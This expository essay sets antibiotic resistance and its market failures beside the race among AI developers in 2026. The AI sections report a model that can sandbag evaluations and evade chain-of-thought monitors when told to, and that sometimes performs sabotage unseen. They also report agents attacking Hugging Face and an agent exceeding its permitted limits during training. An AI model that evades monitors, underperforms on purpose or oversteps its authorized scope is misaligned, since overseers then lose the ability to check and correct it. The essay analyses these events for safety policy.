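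The person who decides to use the drug bears almost none of this harm. A doctor often can't tell quickly whether an infection is bacterial or viral, and antibiotics do nothing against viruses. Prescribing one just in case protects the patient and reassures them both. Any small amount of resistance the course adds harms the whole population, so the patient's own share is negligible. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates that at least 28 percent of the antibiotics Americans get outside hospital are unnecessary. A farmer who gives antibiotics to healthy pigs to prevent disease or speed up their growth is in the same position as the doctor, and one who stops may lose money to neighbours who carry on.

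The CDC's *Antibiotic Resistance Threats in the United States* (2019) lists when important drugs came into use and when somebody first identified resistant bacteria:

| Drug | Introduced | First resistance identified |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 1941 | 1942 |
| Vancomycin | 1958 | 1988 |
| Methicillin | 1960 | 1960 |
| Cefotaxime | 1980 | 1983 |
| Imipenem | 1985 | 1996 |
| Daptomycin | 2003 | 2004 |
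| Ceftazidime–avibactam | 2015 | 2015 |

An antibiotic can remain useful after resistance to it first appears. Penicillin still cures syphilis, for example. Resistance to vancomycin took 30 years to appear, probably in part because doctors used the drug sparingly until the 1980s.

### The burden and the shrinking pipeline

The largest study of the harm, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (*The Lancet*, 2024), estimates that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, meaning that these people would have lived if the same infection had been treatable. Another 3.57 million people died with a resistant infection but might have died anyway. The study projects that direct deaths will reach 1.91 million a year by 2050 and total 39 million between 2025 and 2050.

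These are model estimates, and data from poor countries are sparse. Direct deaths in 2021 were only slightly higher than in 1990, although the world's population had grown by nearly half. Deaths from resistance fell by more than 50 percent among children under five, largely because vaccines and cleaner water prevented infections, but rose by more than 80 percent among people over 70.

Antibiotic resistance is increasing. The World Health Organization (WHO) found in its *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* that one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance increased in over 40 percent of the combinations of drug and bacterium that WHO monitors. The true share of resistant infections may be lower than one in six, because laboratories in many countries test mainly patients who are very ill or haven't responded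 to treatment.

The number of antibacterial treatments in clinical trials fell from 97 in 2023 to 90 in 2025, according to a WHO review. WHO considered only 15 of the 90 innovative, and only 5 worked against at least one of the bacteria it ranks as most urgent.

A growing need for new antibiotics doesn't make them more profitable, although it should on Simon's account of scarcity. A sensible health service reserves a new antibiotic for patients whom older drugs can't help. This keeps the drug effective for longer, but the company sells very little of it. Patients who get it need it for a week or two, whereas people take drugs for high blood pressure for decades. By the time resistance has made the new antibiotic widely necessary, its patent may have expired.

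The American company Achaogen won approval in June 2018 for plazomicin, an antibiotic against some of the most dangerous resistant infections. Achaogen sold less than $1 million of the drug that year and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. Novartis and Sanofi, two of the largest drug companies, gave up their antibiotic research in 2018.

### What AI and subscriptions can change

The best evidence for optimism comes from laboratories that use AI to find new antibiotics. In August 2025 James Collins and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported using generative AI to propose more than 36 million compounds, most of them unlike any existing drug. Other programs predicted which ones would kill bacteria without harming human cells. The team managed to make and test 24 of them, and 7 worked. In mice, one cleared drug-resistant staphylococcus from infected skin and another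 worked against drug-resistant gonorrhoea.

Seven out of 24 is an excellent hit rate for chemistry this new, but manufacturing was already a bottleneck. Chemical suppliers could make only two of the roughly 80 candidates the team picked against gonorrhoea.

AI also helps explain how a drug works. Jon Stokes's laboratory at McMaster University in Canada reported in October 2025 that a program had correctly predicted how a new compound, enterololin, attacks bacteria. Stokes estimated that confirming the prediction took six months and $60,000, whereas such work can take two years and cost millions. Enterololin kills a narrow group of gut bacteria and leaves most others alone, so using it should encourage less resistance in the rest.

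No regulator has yet approved an antibiotic that AI designed. Most promising compounds fail in human trials, and these trials cost far more than the laboratory work. If a new antibiotic cost $1 billion to develop, with a quarter of that spent before trials, and AI made the early work free, the company would still need to earn back $750 million from a drug that doctors are trying not to use. Cheaper discovery helps, and will help more if AI also picks compounds that are less likely to fail, but a shortage of good drugs isn't the only problem, since Achaogen had a good drug and still failed.

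Britain has tried to solve this with subscriptions. In 2022 the National Health Service in England began paying two companies up to £10 million a year each for ceftazidime–avibactam and another reserve antibiotic, cefiderocol. The fee depends on the drug's value to the health service and stays the same however many doses doctors prescribe, so the company has no reason to push sales and is paid even if the drug goes unused. The government has since extended the scheme to the rest of the United Kingdom.

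Ten million pounds a year will not pay for an antibiotic by itself, but Britain has about 3 percent of the world economy. If other countries paid in proportion, the company would get roughly £330 million a year, which would probably be enough. But each country can use the drug whether or not it helped pay to develop it. An American bill to offer much larger subscriptions has stalled in several successive Congresses.

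Charities and governments can also fund the trials directly. The non-profit Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership sponsored the main trial of zoliflodacin, a new type of gonorrhoea treatment that the American regulator approved in December 2025.

### New drugs and restraint

Discovering antibiotics faster doesn't help if people wear them out proportionally faster. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new class of antibiotic arrives every ten years and stays effective for 30, so doctors have three working classes at any time. If discovery becomes twice as fast, they have six. They also have six if discovery stays the same but they use each class half as much and it lasts 60 years. But if discovery doubles and doctors respond by using every class twice as heavily, each lasts only 15 years and they still have three. Similarly, whether safer technology reduces risk depends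 on whether safety improves faster than the number of people who can misuse the technology grows.

Restraint has worked on a large scale at least once. Chinese farmers used to make pigs grow faster with colistin, a last-resort antibiotic for people. In 2015 scientists discovered a gene that protects bacteria from colistin and spreads on plasmids, and China banned the drug as a growth promoter in 2017. Yang Wang and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2020 that colistin resistance in *E. coli* from pigs fell from 34 percent in 2015–16 to 5 percent in 2017–18. The proportion of people carrying *E. coli* with the gene fell from 14 to 6 percent by 2019. The study had no comparison country, but such a large and rapid fall is hard to explain without the ban.

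Resistance does not always decline like this, because some resistant bacteria survive well even when nobody is using the drug. This is the most important difference from fishing. Fish breed, so a catch limit can be enough to restore a stock, and better boats then make fishing cheaper. Limiting antibiotic use mostly slows the loss of effective drugs, so new ones are still needed.

Strict limits on antibiotics can also kill people, which catch limits rarely do. In many poor countries, more patients lack antibiotics they need than take antibiotics they don't need. The *Lancet* study estimates that better care for infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, while new drugs against an especially resistant group of bacteria could prevent 11 million. Regulators therefore have to prevent wasteful use while expanding necessary use, and they can't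 do that just by counting doses the way they can count fish at the dock.

Better diagnosis makes this easier. In 2024 the £8 million Longitude Prize, a ten-year British competition, went to a test for urinary infections. It can show within 15 minutes whether a patient has a bacterial infection, and within 45 minutes which antibiotic will work. A doctor who has the result no longer needs to prescribe just in case, so the patient loses nothing from restraint. Widespread use doesn't make the test less effective, as it does with antibiotics.

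## AI developers in 2025 and 2026

The record on advanced AI covers only a few years, compared with decades for fishing and antibiotics, and comes mostly from the companies in the race. The two leaders are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. During 2026 both reported dangerous failures, pauses in their own work, and advances in safety research.

### Automated safety research

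Andreessen expects AI to supply the researchers who will solve the problems technology creates. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a small version of this idea at Anthropic. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train faults out of other AI models.

The researchers chose ten well-known faults, such as deceiving users, inventing facts, and agreeing with whatever the user believes (sycophancy). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, apply it to a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and get a score. Agents could also build on each other's results.

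The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour a method closed, across three to five benchmarks (standard tests). Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closed 40 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 percent on another would score 20 percent, and one that made no progress on one of the benchmarks would score zero. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

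The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But they did not eliminate the faults. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, the agents closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. However, the humans could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Luck raises the top score among many attempts. If 150 methods all truly scored 20 percent and measurement error was typically 2 points, the best would appear to score about 25 percent.

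In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, close to the 72 percent scored by the version Anthropic released after full safety training.

Anthropic's study of Claude is good evidence that AI can make some safety research much cheaper. But the company was reporting on its own product, and Claude both did the research and checked it for cheating. Claude found cheating in 2.4 percent of the attempts, none of which produced a reported result. Other researchers can repeat the experiments on small models, because the code and benchmarks are public, but not the one on an unreleased version of Claude. The agents need a benchmark to work towards, so they cannot yet do much about faults that nobody knows how to measure.

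### A model that is harder to monitor

A month later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to check. Such models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Developers use other AI systems to read it for signs that a model is about to do something it shouldn't.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than Sol had over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to underperform on an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. It could also sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage the testers had requested. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's more detailed safety document calls the change a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers had co-written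 a paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

These tests mostly show what Astra can do when told to hide. OpenAI found that it was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

Whether that makes Astra safer depends on how much misbehavior the monitors miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model misbehaves seriously in 10 of every 10,000 tasks and the monitors miss 5 percent of these cases, so 0.5 go unnoticed. A new model misbehaves half as often, but the monitors miss 20 percent, so 1 goes unnoticed, twice as many as before. A fall in the number of flags is also harder to interpret if the monitors rely on reasoning that now reveals less. OpenAI deserves credit for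 publishing a result that reflects badly on its product, but outsiders cannot work out the net effect from what it published.

Competition could make models' reasoning harder to read. Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, a more efficient design in which a model processes information through the same layers several times before writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. A company that gave up the design on its own would be at a disadvantage to rivals that used it.

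### Promises to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that promise in the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

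OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must meet certain conditions, including publicly disclosing the adjustment.

Both policies make a company's precautions depend on what its rivals do, which is fairly direct evidence that competition weakens precautions. A reasonable defence is that a careful company that stops alone may just let a careless one take the lead. But a pledge that lapses in a close race doesn't bind companies when they have the strongest reason to cut corners.

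### Whether the precautions came before the harm

Even so, both companies stopped some of their work later that year. The table sets out what prompted them.

| What happened | What the company did |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models | Moved to contain the agents on 20 July, and later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
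| From April: Anthropic's models breach three organizations during security tests | Disclosed the breaches on 30 July, then halted external security tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks |
| 7 August: OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra has critical hacking ability | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls |
| 20 September: an OpenAI agent goes beyond its permitted limits during training | Stopped that training run, then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models |
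| September: GPT-6.1 Astra does not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests | Shelved the public release planned for October |

The July attack happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

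In the first two cases, the stronger precautions came after the AI systems had harmed outsiders. In the others, the companies acted on a warning sign, before any publicly known harm. The September pause is harder to classify because accounts of it differ. The Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's report, said the training run of 20 September triggered the pause, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

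This record is better than one might expect from the race models. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and gave up a product launch a month later. As in aviation, the companies also published accounts that their rivals could learn from. But no regulator could order every developer to fix the same fault, as the FAA can order every operator of a type of plane to do.

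The completed pauses were also short. OpenAI released Astra about six weeks after learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, although it had added stricter isolation and monitoring by then. In September it said it would resume the paused training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

A company has strong selfish reasons to stop agents that break into other people's computers, since it may face lawsuits, investigations and worried customers. These pauses are therefore better evidence of how companies respond to dangers they can be blamed for than of how they respond to dangers they share with everyone. The pauses were also possible because the early failures did little damage. If the first failure had caused irreversible harm, a pause would have come too late to prevent it.

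### Amodei's case for pacing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a general slowdown in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that development could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. Second, the attack on Hugging Face showed him what a badly behaved group of AI agents would do with the abilities it had. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

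Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a slowdown made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models do show the relevant faults, so he expects an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. This is similar to Weinberg's idea of buying time, but in Amodei's version restraint provides the time for technical work.

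He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

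Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the call for pacing and said his company would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported Amodei. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during a test.

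Some employees had gone further than their bosses. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned shortly before the essay appeared, warning that AI could kill everyone.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown could protect its lead. Karpf does not want the industry to police itself, even if its leaders are sincere. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes the same tension at xAI, which raised $20 billion to speed up its own development. This doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger, but it is a good reason to want someone other than the leading company to set the speed.

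Amodei partly agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing. He still rejects a complete pause because he considers it infeasible, thinks the benefits of AI are too great to give up, and believes companies can build it safely.

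He also describes a way competition can improve safety. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, he says. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators is some support for this "race to the top". But recruits can compare companies only on practices they can see, much as air passengers cannot tell a safe airline from one twice as dangerous.

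The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the promise about evaluators has already weakened. The companies are giving evaluators access, but less than an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. He also supports independent audits but doubts they will have much force, because a company could probably satisfy the wording of a risk-assessment law without fulfilling its purpose.

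### Resilience instead of a general slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the whole industry did not need to slow down. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. On this view, a company that finds a problem with its product should hold that product back, and the others can carry on. This rule is sensible for faults in one company's product, but it gives no company a reason to slow down for a danger that all of them create together.

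President Trump rejected a slowdown. He said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that a smart president was all the country needed to keep AI under control.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and governments adopt new methods slowly even when the technology improves quickly. They think this will give people time to notice problems and adapt. Because they believe nobody can predict those problems well, they favor policies that would help in many possible futures and give priority to resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit harm when it happens and recover from it.

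They think the best place to stop misuse is often outside the AI model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but email filters and browsers can block fraud whoever wrote the message. In computer security, defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. This resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's result that growing investment can eventually favour the defender.

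Narayanan and Kapoor are also wary of restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies. Such a policy becomes harder to enforce as the cost of building a given model falls, and it makes everyone dependent on a few systems, so one flaw could do damage everywhere at once. They regard races as a familiar problem that regulators can deal with industry by industry. Self-driving car companies that took safety seriously did better, they argue, because accidents were visible and people knew whom to blame. Companies do not always benefit from taking safety seriously, as with social media, where much of the harm falls on society at large.

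The events of July partly support their view. Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it within days, and the damage was small. Better computer security would help against attacks by criminals, governments or badly supervised AI agents, and it doesn't require a treaty.

Slow adoption gives people little protection from the danger Amodei fears. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new system, but agents already running in a laboratory could do harm before anyone else adopts them. Resilience works only if enough survives the first failure for people to learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will cause such a catastrophe soon, but someone who thinks it might has reason to want both resilience and restraint. Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be useful in either case.

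### Whether slowing down gives China the lead

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would catch up. Even people who fear losing control of AI may find this somewhat persuasive, because they might trust a Chinese developer even less than an American one. Amodei takes the objection seriously and, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, wants tighter restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and better protection against the theft of models.

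Some simple arithmetic shows why he connects the two. Suppose that American companies are 12 months ahead and slow to half speed while China continues at full speed. China catches up after 24 months, in which the Americans have made 12 months' worth of progress, so they have gained 12 extra months for safety work. If they stop completely, China catches up in 12 months, and they have again gained 12. A lead of 12 months therefore buys 12 months, however the leader spreads the slowdown. If export controls reduce China's speed by a fifth, slowing to half speed buys 20 months instead. (These numbers are invented. They also leave out copying. If Chinese developers learn mostly from American models, a slower leader will slow them down too.)

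Chinese officials and newspapers see American export controls as a threat. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and keep an American monopoly. So the export controls that would give American companies more time to slow down may make it harder to get China to slow down too, an effect similar to the one missile defence had on the nuclear balance.

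In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reject the premise that racing is the safer choice. They argue that the United States might lose, and that whoever won might lose control of the AI it had built. A race could also start a war, because each side might fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps including the ability to find its rival's missile submarines. They think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), so an American sprint could provoke China into racing.

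That judgment about China could be wrong, and it is hard to check. Rendall and colleagues point out that satellites can count missile silos, but AI systems are hard to count and their abilities are hard to measure, so an agreement would need new methods of verification. The two governments have made a modest start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September and Amodei welcomed.

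### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It is one page long. Each company promises to:

- monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, particularly in computer security, biology and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not break into other systems;
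- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the accord's main clauses. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

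The accord addresses real weaknesses. Its first promise covers the kind of behaviour seen in the July attack, and an outside auditor might notice problems that a company's own staff have missed or prefer not to report. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant step forward because the leaders of every major American lab had signed it.

However, nobody can enforce the accord. Trump described it as "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, which also reports that the head of Microsoft attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore choose its own evaluator, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to be lenient. Boeing's employees had a similar conflict of interest when they certified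 the 737 MAX for the FAA.

The four promises also set no limit on the speed of development and include no test result that would force a company to stop. They do not require companies to publish what the auditors find, and Chinese developers are not parties to them. The accord sets a common standard for checking safety but lets each company decide what level of safety is enough. In Gan's model of racing labs, a rule that raised safety spending without limiting speed left most of the danger in place.

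### The missing measure of safety progress

Researchers can estimate how fast AI is becoming more capable. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index, and in September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. Nobody publishes an equivalent figure for safety. Yet the speed of safety progress relative to capability determines whether Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can hold back, and it is what Amodei wants pacing to change.

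Chen and colleagues measure how much a method improves one model by comparing the model before and after training. OpenAI compares Astra with Sol, using its own tests and monitors. Neither safety result shows whether the most advanced models are becoming safer from year to year, because a more capable model can do more damage with the same fault and may have faults that weaker models never showed. Companies also rarely say how much of their computing power goes into safety research.

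The worst failures should be rare, which makes them hard to measure directly. If a model behaved perfectly in 54,000 tasks, about as many as OpenAI used, that would show with 95 percent confidence only that it seriously misbehaves in fewer than about 1 task in 18,000. At a million tasks a day, it could still seriously misbehave more than 50 times a day. A useful measure would need far more tests, and outsiders would have to run the same tests on every company's models without the models being able to detect them.

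Testing may also become slower as the models improve. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could advance more slowly than capability, because some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. A researcher can run 48 half-hour experiments one after another in a day, but only about 120 three-day experiments in a year. A company can run many at once, but that takes computing power it could otherwise use to get ahead of its rivals.
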